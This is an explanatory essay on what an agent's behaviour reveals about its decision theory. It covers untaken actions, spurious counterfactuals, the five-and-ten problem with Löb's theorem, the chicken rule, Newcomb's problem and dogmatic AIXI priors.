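# Untaken actions and spurious counterfactuals: what behaviour can show about a learner's decision theory

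## What does it mean to identify a learner's decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions, given what the chooser values and what it expects each action to lead to. These rules apply to anything that chooses actions by comparing their expected results, including programs that learn from experience. Identifying a learner's decision theory means finding out which rule produces its choices. The usual evidence is a record of what the learner did and what happened next.

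A learner that takes an action sees the result, but it usually doesn't see what would have followed from the actions it passed over. An observer reading the record of its behaviour has the same limitation. An *untaken action* is one that is available to the agent but that its policy (its settled way of choosing) never selects. A *counterfactual belief* is what the agent expects would happen if it took an action, including one it will not take. The agent leaves actions untaken because of its counterfactual beliefs about them, but its own experience never tests those beliefs, so they can stay wrong indefinitely.

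A *spurious counterfactual* is a mistaken judgement that an action would turn out badly, based only on the fact that the agent does not take it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent reasons about itself as part of the world, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that such a judgement keeps the agent from taking the action and so may remove the feedback that would correct it. Their standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasons its way into taking a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar one.

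### The parts of a learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. An observer can see the policy in the agent's behaviour, at least for the situations the agent meets. In many learners, the policy is produced by a set of estimated action values and a selection rule that turns those estimates into choices. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues build their analysis on this division in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

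The estimates come from experience. In the simplest case, where each choice brings one reward and nothing carries over, the learner compares the reward with its current estimate for the action it took and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward. If the step size is one tenth, an action valued at 5 that pays only 3 drops to 4.8. The estimates for the other actions stay where they were. (A learner that stores its estimates in a neural network may shift those too, because networks generalise, but the new information still concerns only the action taken.)

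The simplest selection rule is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest estimate. A greedy learner easily gets stuck, because it never tries an action that starts with a low estimate and so never revises that estimate. Designers therefore add *exploration*, which means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best, in order to learn. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *epsilon-greedy* rule as taking the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picking at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the better-looking one 95% of the time, because the random draw includes that action too. Bell and colleagues draw only among the other actions, which lowers the figure to 90%.

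A common alternative, softmax or Boltzmann exploration, ties the probabilities to the size of the estimates. In Murphy's comparison of the two rules, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 lead the epsilon-greedy learner to split its choices 5% to 95%, and the softmax learner 45% to 55%. For estimates of 1 and 9, the epsilon-greedy split is the same, but the softmax learner almost never takes the worse action. How much behaviour reveals about a learner's beliefs therefore depends on the rule that connects them. An observer who knows that a learner uses softmax, and how much randomness its settings allow, can work out the gap between two estimates from choice frequencies, whereas epsilon-greedy choices show only which estimate is higher.

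An *on-policy* method learns from actions that the agent's current policy selected, while an *off-policy* method can also use actions that another policy selected, including those in human demonstrations. The terms apply to questions too. How well a policy performs is an on-policy question if that policy produced the data, and an off-policy question if a different one did. Asking what reward an untaken action would have produced is the hardest kind of off-policy question, because the data contain no instance of that action.

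### Newcomb's problem and two expected values

The leading decision theories agree when the choice is between two levers or between restaurants, but they disagree in cases like Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds a small sum. The opaque box holds a large sum if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor acts before the agent chooses. Nozick's sums were a thousand dollars and a million; Bell and colleagues use 5 and 10.

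| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

In each column, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. Yet agents who take one box usually get 10, while agents who take both usually get 5.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice cannot affect a prediction already made, so a CDT agent treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. If it thinks the box is full with probability f, it expects 10f from taking the opaque box alone and 10f + 5 from taking both, so it takes both for any value of f.

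An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected value conditional on taking it. The agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If it thinks the predictor is right with probability q, it expects 10q from taking one box and 15 − 10q from taking both. When q = 0.9, these values are 9 and 6, so the agent takes one box. The two values are equal at q = 0.75.

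In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) expresses the contrast in statistical notation. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), what the average utility would be if an outside intervention made everyone do a. The two averages differ even without a predictor in the smoking lesion problem, where a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers then have more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking does no harm, which lowers EDT's average for smoking but not CDT's.

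Philosophers still dispute which decision rule is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. We can ask which rule a given agent follows without settling this dispute.

Untaken actions are a problem for both formulas. The evidential one divides by the probability of the action, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is certain it will never take both boxes has to divide zero by zero. A causal agent doesn't divide by that probability, but it still needs an expectation for the action it avoids, and this has to come from a causal model that it has never tested by taking the action.

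In the version of the problem that Bell and colleagues give to learning agents, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how each random draw from it will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. At any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But the average payoff is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to take one box every time. An environment like this is *policy-dependent*, meaning that its response depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. Bell and colleagues give the everyday example of self-driving cars, where other drivers who know that a certain model never takes risks will cut in front of it more often. They also prove which policies a learner can settle on in such environments, and the optimal policy is not always among them.

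### What it takes for data to identify something

Data *identify* a property of an agent if no two agents that differ in the property would produce the same data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 to separate this question from the uncertainty of small samples. He was interested in the limits on what can be learned "even from an infinite number of observations". A longer record cannot distinguish two agents that would always produce the same data.

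Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, reduce identification to three ingredients: a set of candidates, a function from each candidate to what the observer sees, and a function from each candidate to what the observer wants to know. Identification fails when two candidates have the same value under the first function but different values under the second. For example, knowing that a number's square is 4 does not identify the number, which may be 2 or −2. If we assume that the number is not negative, the same observation identifies it as 2.

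Another of their examples, missing data, is very close to the learner's problem with untaken actions. Suppose a survey records answers only from the people who respond. The distribution of the recorded answers can't identify the distribution of the missing ones without some assumption linking the two groups, because any distribution of missing answers is compatible with the recorded ones. The actions a learner takes correspond to the people who respond, and the actions it avoids correspond to the people who don't.

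### Two levers

Suppose two learners, A and B, each choose forever between a safe lever, which gives a reward of 5 on every pull, and a lever they have never tried. Both are greedy and use a step size of 0.1. Both correctly value the safe lever at 5, but A estimates the untried lever's value at 0, while B estimates it at 4.9.

Both pull the safe lever, receive 5, and pull it again. After a million rounds their records are identical, and neither learner has had any reason to revise its estimate for the other lever. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) calls such pairs *observationally equivalent*. Even if an observer assumes that the learner is greedy, they can conclude only that its estimate for the untried lever is no higher than 5. The records don't depend on what that lever would actually return, so it might return 8, in which case both learners are wrong and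 are losing 3 a round.

Now suppose the safe lever's reward drops to 3. After one such pull, both learners lower their estimate for it to 4.8. That is below B's estimate of 4.9 for the untried lever, so B switches on the next round. A keeps pulling the safe lever, because its estimate for that lever falls towards 3 but never gets near 0. The observer can now tell the learners apart. The observer can also place B's estimate for the untried lever between 4.8 and 5, because B stayed when its estimate for the safe lever was 5 and switched when it fell to 4.8. If the untried lever does give 8, only B will find out.

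To infer B's belief from when it switches, an observer must know how B learns. Suppose that B values each lever at the plain average of everything it has paid, and that the safe lever had paid 5 a thousand times before it got worse. The average then takes 53 bad pulls to fall below 4.9. An observer who wrongly assumed a step size of one tenth would conclude from the switch after 53 pulls that B's estimate for the untried lever was about 3.01. That is almost 2 below the true estimate of 4.9, even though the data and arithmetic are correct.

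*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the same method for an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. As conditions vary, an agent playing optimally switches treatments at the point where their expected utilities cross, and an observer can solve the equation for that point to get the agent's implicit estimates of what the treatments do. This works only if the observer knows the agent's utilities and conditions vary enough to reach the crossing. Conditions did not vary enough while the safe lever paid 5.

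### Prediction, belief and rule

Someone watching A and B might want to know what each will do next, what each believes would happen if it pulled the other lever, or what rule each uses to choose an action given its beliefs. Answering one of these questions does not automatically answer the others.

While the safe lever pays 5, an observer can easily predict what A and B will do but can't determine what they believe. Prediction gets harder when conditions change, but it still doesn't require a full account of their beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's world model, its internal picture of how the environment works, and examines which actions remain possible given all the world models that fit the behaviour. An observer who knew how A and B learn could say in advance that if the safe lever's payoff dropped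 to 3, a greedy learner might switch or stay, and would certainly stay if its estimate for the other lever was below 3.

Belief is harder to identify. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that a recovered model of the environment can explain an agent's policy well and still differ from the true dynamics, so observing the policy is not enough to determine the model.

The learner's decision rule is a further unknown. Sjölander's framework gives each agent a subjective model and a separate decision theory, which together fix the action of a CDT or EDT agent. Different pairs can therefore produce the same action. An EDT agent that thinks Newcomb's predictor is right only 70% of the time expects 7 from one box and 8 from both, so it takes both, as a CDT agent does. The levers can't distinguish the two theories either, however their payouts change. A learner's choice is linked to its reward only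 through the pull itself, so each lever has the same value under CDT as under EDT.

Identifying a learner's decision theory thus means identifying its counterfactual beliefs and its rule of choice, and predictions of its behaviour matter only as evidence about these. All the examples so far have also assumed that the agent wants only money or reward, which is a large assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer who knows neither an agent's goals nor how rational it is cannot split its policy uniquely into a goal and a method of planning, even after seeing the policy at work in many environments. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. The observer also needs assumptions about what the agent values or how it reasons, which observation alone cannot supply.

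## How can an agent prove that the better option is worse?

Learner A, in the two-lever example, could be wrong about the untried lever because it had no experience of it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has all the information it needs. It chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, cares only about money, and can read both its environment's program and its own. Yet some agents in this position take the five, after validly proving that if they take the ten, they get nothing.

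### Where the problem came from

The problem grew out of attempts to program *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. For each policy it might follow, a UDT agent calculates the utility to expect given that its algorithm follows that policy. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, built a version that uses formal proofs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent is a deterministic program inside a deterministic world program, and it can read both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". It then returns the action for which it has proved the largest u.

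Most of these sentences have a false "if" part, because the agent will return only one action. In classical logic, such a conditional is true whatever its "then" part. Here, that rule protects the agent. Suppose the agent could prove that it won't take the ten. It could then also prove that taking the ten pays a million, so it would take the ten, making the statement it first proved false. So if the proof system proves only truths and the length limit is generous, the agent can't prove that it won't take the ten.

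Other proof-searching agents have no such protection. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) works through a case and credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the danger first. Action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent acts on it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. The program searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields at most 5. It finds a valid one, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Vladimir Nesov observed in the comments that this program differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs. An agent that checks every proof for validity can therefore still be led to a bad action.

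Fallenstein's December 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, set out which designs have the fault and which avoid it.

### Two short programs

Demski and Garrabrant present the problem with a universe program U and an agent program A. In outline:

```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5

A:  for a long fixed time, look for a proof of
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
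    with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
    if some proof has x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent, A, and the universe are programs that can refer to each other's source code, and A can refer to its own, through a programming technique called quining. The universe pays out whatever amount the agent picks. The agent picks 10 unless it finds a proof that picking 5 pays more. If the search runs long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and returns 5, even though the design looks cautious because nobody would expect the proof to exist.

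### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". If a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

A consistent system of this strength can't prove □P → P for every P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system can't prove that about itself. Löb's theorem extends this to all sentences by showing that the system proves □P → P only when it can prove P.

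The proof of the theorem uses Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Suppose ψ is provable. Then □ψ → P is provable, and so is □ψ, because the system can check a proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of P, so □ψ implies □P. If the system also proves □P → P, then it proves □ψ → P. This is equivalent to ψ, so the system proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and P follows.

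In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof in which x = 5 and y = 0. Since x is greater than y, it returns 5. (If it meets a different proof with x > y first, it returns 5 all the same.)
2. Because the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5. The first half of P is true.
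3. Because the agent doesn't return 10, the second half of P has a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs, which the agent can read. Its proof system can therefore carry them out and prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent proves here is true. It can also prove, from the universe's program alone, that if it takes the ten it gets 10. The two results about the ten are consistent, because together they imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, which is true.

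Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten has low value, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The agent is worse off than learner A, because repeated pulls of the untried lever would have corrected A's estimate, whereas the agent's sentence about the ten stays true as long as the agent takes the five.

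### Why the order of search matters

As Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge, the agent above is built so that a proof can move it from the ten to the five but never the other way. A fairer agent would accept any proof of what both actions pay and take the action that pays more according to that proof. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because reading the payoffs off the universe's two lines is about as short as a proof can be.

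A small change can remove this safety. cousin_it imagined adding a long, pointless calculation to the branch that returns 10. An ordinary proof that the branch returns 10 has to follow the calculation to its end. A spurious proof relies only on the agent not entering that branch, so it can skip the calculation and may now be shorter. A designer who made the search start with short proofs, to save time, would have introduced the fault by accident.

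Perhaps the agent could tell the two sorts of proof apart. Under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a reader proposed discarding a conditional if its shortest proof works by refuting its "if" part. Slepnev replied that small changes to the formal system can make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on details unrelated to the choice. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against using proof length by describing a universe where action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. Every other action yields 5. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent reasoning within it has no ordinary proof that action 1 yields 10, however long it searches. Comparing proof lengths therefore can't lead the agent to the sensible evaluation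 in this case.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, showed exactly how the order matters for one class of agents. Each agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action and knows the order of its lists. It goes down each list, using an oracle (an imaginary device that can always determine whether a statement is provable) to check whether the action provably leads to each payoff. It stores the first payoff the oracle confirms for each action, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff at the top of each list.

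Suppose the list for the five-dollar bill starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. If the agent could prove that it won't take the ten, it would store 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and so it wouldn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, the agent does prove this, and it takes the five. Now suppose 10 is moved to the top of the ten's list, while the bills and the oracle stay the same. A proof that the agent won't take the ten would lead it to store 10 for the ten and then take it, which would make the proof wrong. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and the agent takes the ten.

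### Probabilities instead of proofs

Agents that reason with probabilities have a version of the same trouble. To value the ten, such an agent conditions on taking it:

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

Standard Bayesian theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own program is certain of its action before it acts. If that action is taking the five, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten is 0/0, as in Newcomb's problem. The rules of probability don't determine this value. They require only that the conditional probability multiplied by P(A = 10) equal the probability of both events together, and any number satisfies this because both sides are 0.

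An obvious repair, keeping every action's probability slightly above zero, guarantees little, as Gary Drescher described in a forum comment. Suppose action B yields 5 for certain, and action A yields 10 unless event G happens, in which case it yields 0. The agent thinks G has a probability of 0.1, so A should be worth about 9. But suppose the agent also gives A a probability of 0.001, and A and G together 0.0006. The chance of G given A is then 0.6, which makes A worth 4, so the agent takes B. Its overall probability for G can still be 0.1, because outcomes involving A hardly affect the total. These beliefs are consistent, so, as Drescher noted, something beyond consistency would have to rule them out.

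Checking the agent's beliefs for accuracy doesn't rule them out either. The first comment under Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that gives 1000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. An agent believes, each with 99% confidence, that action 1 would give 1 and that action 2 would give 5. It takes action 2 and receives 5. Both beliefs are true when read as classical conditionals, so a scorer who rewards confidence in true statements would give the agent a high score.

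Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why an agent's uncertainty about itself often doesn't prevent this problem. Real agents may always have some such uncertainty, since even an agent that knows its program perfectly can't be sure of its hardware. One reason is that an agent which is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still conclude, within that 95%, that taking the ten is worse. If the ten looks worth 0 in those cases and 10 in the rest, its overall value is 0.5, far below 5.

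Their other reason is that an improbable action may occur only in unusual circumstances. Suppose an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. Say that the right path is worth 10 and the left path 5, and that a damaged agent ends up with nothing. Conditional on going right, the agent expects 0, so it always goes left. The conditional probability is well defined and even accurate, because this agent never goes right with its circuits intact, but it is useless for judging the path itself. As in the smoking lesion problem, a common cause, here the damage, produces both the action and the bad result. A CDT agent would avoid the mistake if its causal model separated the turn from the damage. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* likewise finds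 that uncertainty helps little, and objects to judging a choice by whatever circumstances would have led the agent to make it.

Random slips raise a further difficulty when the environment contains copies of the agent, as Newcomb's problem does if the predictor works by running the agent's program. In the discussion under the 2012 post, cousin_it pointed out that the result depends on whether the copies slip together. If they slip independently, a slip by the agent carries no information about the prediction. If they share one source of randomness, whoever set up the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself. (Making the agent actually take every action from time to time is a different remedy, with its own problems.)

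### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's remedy for proof-based agents adds a step before the usual search. If the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Forum members call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*.

Slepnev put the rule into an agent with an oracle for provability. The agent first checks, for each action, whether it can prove that it won't take that action. If it can, it takes the action. If it can't prove this for any action, it finds a provable payoff for each one and takes the action with the highest payoff.

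If the agent could prove the spurious claim that taking the ten pays 0, it could also prove that it won't take the ten, because it can already prove from the universe's program that taking the ten pays 10. The chicken rule would then make it take the ten, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system, meaning one that proves only truths, therefore never proves that the ten pays 0. The agent can prove only the payoffs in the universe's program, so it takes the ten. By the same argument, Slepnev's agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where it can prove that one box pays a million and two boxes pay a thousand.

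The rule never has to fire, because its presence in the program prevents the proofs that would trigger it. Benson-Tilsen found that among agents with known search orders, only something equivalent to the rule is sure to protect the agent. The agent must start every list with the best conceivable payoff. With any other order, there is some set of payoffs for which it fails to choose the best action.

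Even so, Benson-Tilsen does not consider the solution wholly satisfactory. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge deliberately, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action whose probability is zero, but in one leading framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Slepnev's version relies on an oracle that no computer can implement, and it fails if some action has no provable payoff, which often happens in games between agents that aren't identical. Agents of this kind also go wrong in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, which belongs with the discussion of random exploration.

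The proof that the rule works in the simple cases still holds, but these objections raise doubt about whether the rule explains anything. It prevents one route to a bad evaluation of an untaken action without defining what a good evaluation would be.

### Is the word "if" to blame?

Many readers will want to object much earlier, at step 3 of the proof. The classical conditional, or *material implication*, is true whenever its "if" part is false, but nobody means that by "if I took the ten, I would get nothing". On this view, the agent's designers have mistranslated "if", and the agent has discovered nothing about the ten.

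This diagnosis of the spurious proof is right, because the argument fails without the vacuous truth in step 3. But material implication causes trouble only when an agent must compare the action it takes with the alternatives, as any utility maximiser must. Fallenstein compares the faulty agents with a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that uses the same "if" and is immune. Their agent acts once it has proved that its action achieves a goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. It relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, so the "if" part is true.

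The agent could instead replace the conditional by deleting itself from the universe's program, inserting "10" where its own output was, and running the result. In the five-and-ten problem this gives 10, the correct answer. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this kind of substitution evaluates actions correctly when the payoff depends only on what the agent does.

Newcomb's problem is harder because the universe's program uses the agent's output twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If the agent substitutes only at the choice, it holds the prediction fixed and takes both boxes, as CDT recommends. If it substitutes at both places, it takes one box. The substitution method doesn't specify which places count as the agent, and the predictor may be running a differently written program that always gives the same output as the agent's. Proof-based agents were meant to recognise such copies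 by reasoning about their own output, but that same reasoning makes the spurious proof possible.

The probabilistic cases count against the reply too. Conditional probability isn't material implication, yet it gives 0/0 for an action the agent is certain it won't take, and it leads to the cosmic-ray mistake when the agent isn't certain. So the agent needs a better "if", and not every alternative to material implication will do. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory needs an account of *counterpossibles*, which are counterfactuals whose "if" part is logically impossible. They discuss one attempt based on causal-style graphs and another based on proof search.

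People seem to manage without such an account. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the ten and asks themselves what would happen if they took the five. The answer may be absurd ("I'd have to be blind!"), but it does no harm, because the five is the worse option.

### Three agents that take the five

Suppose an observer watches three agents take the five-dollar bill. The *collector* knows that the ten is genuine but prefers the five because it collects five-dollar bills. The *doubter* wants money and has been told that the ten is counterfeit. The *prover* is Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which wants money, knows that the ten is genuine, and has found the spurious proof. The collector differs from the other two in what it values, the doubter in what it believes about the ten, and the prover in how it evaluates an action it won't take.

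Watching the collector, the doubter and the prover choose again between the same bills doesn't help tell them apart, because each takes the five every time, just as learners A and B both pull the safe lever. The agents also learn nothing that would make them choose differently from one another. The collector gets what it wants. The doubter never tries to spend the ten, much as a learner whose prior makes every experiment look ruinous never runs one. The prover's proof still holds because the two programs it depends on haven't changed.

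We could tell them apart by having a bank certify the ten in front of the agent, and by giving the agent too little thinking time to complete a long proof.

| | Same choice again | Ten certified as genuine | Thinking time cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | takes the five | takes the five | takes the five |
| Doubter | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the five |
| Prover | takes the five | takes the five | takes the ten |

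The certificate distinguishes the doubter from both the collector and the prover, because only the doubter's choice rested on a belief about the bill. The time limit distinguishes the prover from the other two, because the prover falls back on its default when its search finds no proof.

Both tests depend on assumptions that the choices can't confirm. A doubter that distrusts the bank keeps taking the five-dollar bill, as the collector does, and a collector that grabs the larger bill when rushed makes the same choice as the prover. Cutting the thinking time also means altering the prover's program, which an observer may be unable to do. In that case the observer could pay the same amounts by bank transfer. The collector, with no five-dollar bill to gain, would presumably take the 10, while the prover would still take the 5, because it still faces a universe that returns 5 or 10. But an agent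 that preferred less money would also take the 5, so this test works only if the observer has guessed correctly what the collector likes.

An agent can have the same fault even when it chooses sensibly. Suppose one of Benson-Tilsen's agents starts its lists with 0 for both bills and settles ties in favour of the ten. If it could prove that it won't take the five, it would store 0 for the five and at least 0 for the ten, and so take the ten. By Löb's theorem, it does prove that it won't take the five. It therefore takes the ten, having stored a spurious value of 0 for the five, and an observer sees nothing wrong. If the five were replaced with a twenty, the agent would still take the ten, because its proof doesn't depend on what the other bill is worth.

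## Which beliefs and decision theories fit the same record of choices?

The collector, the doubter and the prover show that agents with different beliefs and rules can make the same choices, but not how many beliefs could lie behind a given set of choices. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for one kind of idealised learner with a finite lifetime, any behaviour is optimal under some starting beliefs.

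### A learner that considers every computable world

The learner is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of perfect general intelligence. AIXI is a *Bayesian* agent. It starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, and after each observation it moves probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation best. Its hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could simulate. The prior gives all of them some probability, and gives more to those with shorter programs. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting later rewards for less, and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

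No computer can run AIXI, but its failures are instructive because they can't come from sloppy statistics or from not planning ahead. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth as it follows that policy, but no similar guarantee holds for its estimates of the actions it doesn't take.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's prior depends on a choice of language (strictly, of a universal Turing machine). For pure prediction, this choice hardly matters, because changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter found that the same isn't true of an agent that acts.

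### The dogmatic prior

Averaging all the hypotheses in an ordinary AIXI prior gives a single environment, ξ. For any policy π that a computer could follow, however bad, we can build a second environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π prescribes. From the agent's first departure from π onward, ν gives a reward of 0 at every step, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

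The *dogmatic prior* gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior because ξ gives every computable environment some weight.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen a history h. By Bayes' rule, its current probability for ν is

½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + ½εξ(h)) = 1 / (1 + ε)

The simplification works because ν and ξ give the same probability to anything the agent can see while it follows π, so ν(h) = ξ(h). The agent's probability for ν therefore never changes from its starting value, however long the agent follows π.

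Following π forever has the same value, V, under both ν and ξ. Deviating has value 0 if ν is the true environment and at most 1, the highest possible value, if ξ is. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as V is greater than ε, the agent's only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

Leike and Hutter scale values so that a reward of r at every step has value r. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 0.909, so it values deviating from π at no more than 0.091, even if ξ assigns probability 1 to the other action giving a reward of 1 at every step. If π gives 0.11 at every step, the agent therefore follows π for the rest of its life, even when another action would give 1 at every step.

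Leike and Hutter describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages a third per bit, while guessing by coin toss averages a half. An AIXI that is dogmatic about the first policy will do worse than the coin toss indefinitely, although it updates without error and maximises its expected reward.

### Every policy has a prior

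The agent abandons π only if its prospects under π become bad enough. Over an infinite lifetime this might happen, but an agent with a finite lifetime can meet only finitely many histories. Since ξ always leaves a chance of reward, π has positive value at each of them. If ε is below the smallest of these values, the agent never has a reason to deviate. Leike and Hutter conclude that with a finite lifetime, every policy has some prior that makes it the only optimal one. For an infinite lifetime, they prove the slightly weaker result that, for any computable policy and any positive margin, some prior makes AIXI collect as much reward as that policy, to within that margin, in every environment.

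An observer who knows that an agent is a perfect Bayesian maximiser of reward, but nothing about its prior, therefore can't rule out any behaviour in advance. The observer also can't infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Suppose π is the policy that an agent with the ordinary prior ξ would follow anyway, because it expects 0.6 from π and 0.59 from the best alternative. A dogmatic agent with ε = 0.1 also expects 0.6 from π, but only about 0.054 from the alternative. The two agents act alike at every step and make the same forecasts of what they will see next, so even an observer who could read those forecasts couldn't tell them apart.

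Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which makes every policy equally good for an agent with a given finite lifetime. The prior scrambles the agent's actions with hidden random bits, so the agent expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does. Its behaviour therefore depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Since a tie-breaking rule can produce any pattern, the agent's record might look purposeful even though it believes its actions make no difference.

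A dogmatic agent does reveal its dogmatism if its policy becomes unrewarding enough. If ξ implies that the alternative pays 1 at every step, an agent with ε = 0.1 will leave a policy that pays a steady 0.08. Learner B supplied the same kind of evidence when the safe lever's reward fell. To get this evidence, an observer has to be able to lower the agent's reward a lot. To work out ε from when the agent switches, the observer also has to know what ξ implies about the alternative.

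### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Nobody would deliberately give an agent a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind their bad priors are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. They describe how Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists.

Another idea is to accept a language only if short programs can translate between it and some trusted reference language. But the dogmatic prior does well on this test. Programs from the reference language need only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run in its language, or 4 bits when ε = 0.1. Translating the other way takes roughly as many bits as describing the reference language, ε and π. A simple dogma such as "always pull the left lever" adds few bits to that total. The test also requires choosing a reference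 language, which raises the original question again.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the problem from AIXI to Bayesian learners generally, provided that their hypotheses include environments where some mistakes are permanent and that the prior can weight those hypotheses freely. One exception is a learner that considers only environments where it can always get from any situation to any other. If it is also patient enough, its policy converges to the best one, because none of its hypotheses include permanent mistakes. The dogmatic prior thus depends on the belief that some mistakes are irreversible, which is often reasonable. A forager who refuses an unfamiliar mushroom for this reason will never find out whether it was edible.

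Short-sighted learners can get stuck without any such fear. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) considers a greedy Bayesian choosing between two levers. Its beliefs about the levers are independent, and it considers every average payoff between 0 and 1 possible for each. Suppose it initially expects 0.7 from the first lever and 0.5 from the second. It will try the second only if its estimate for the first falls to 0.5. That fall can't be certain, because a Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it might hold later. The paper proves that the chance of the learner never trying the second lever is at least half the gap between the two initial estimates, or 0.1 here. The second lever may well be the better one, because the first lever's payouts carry no information about it.

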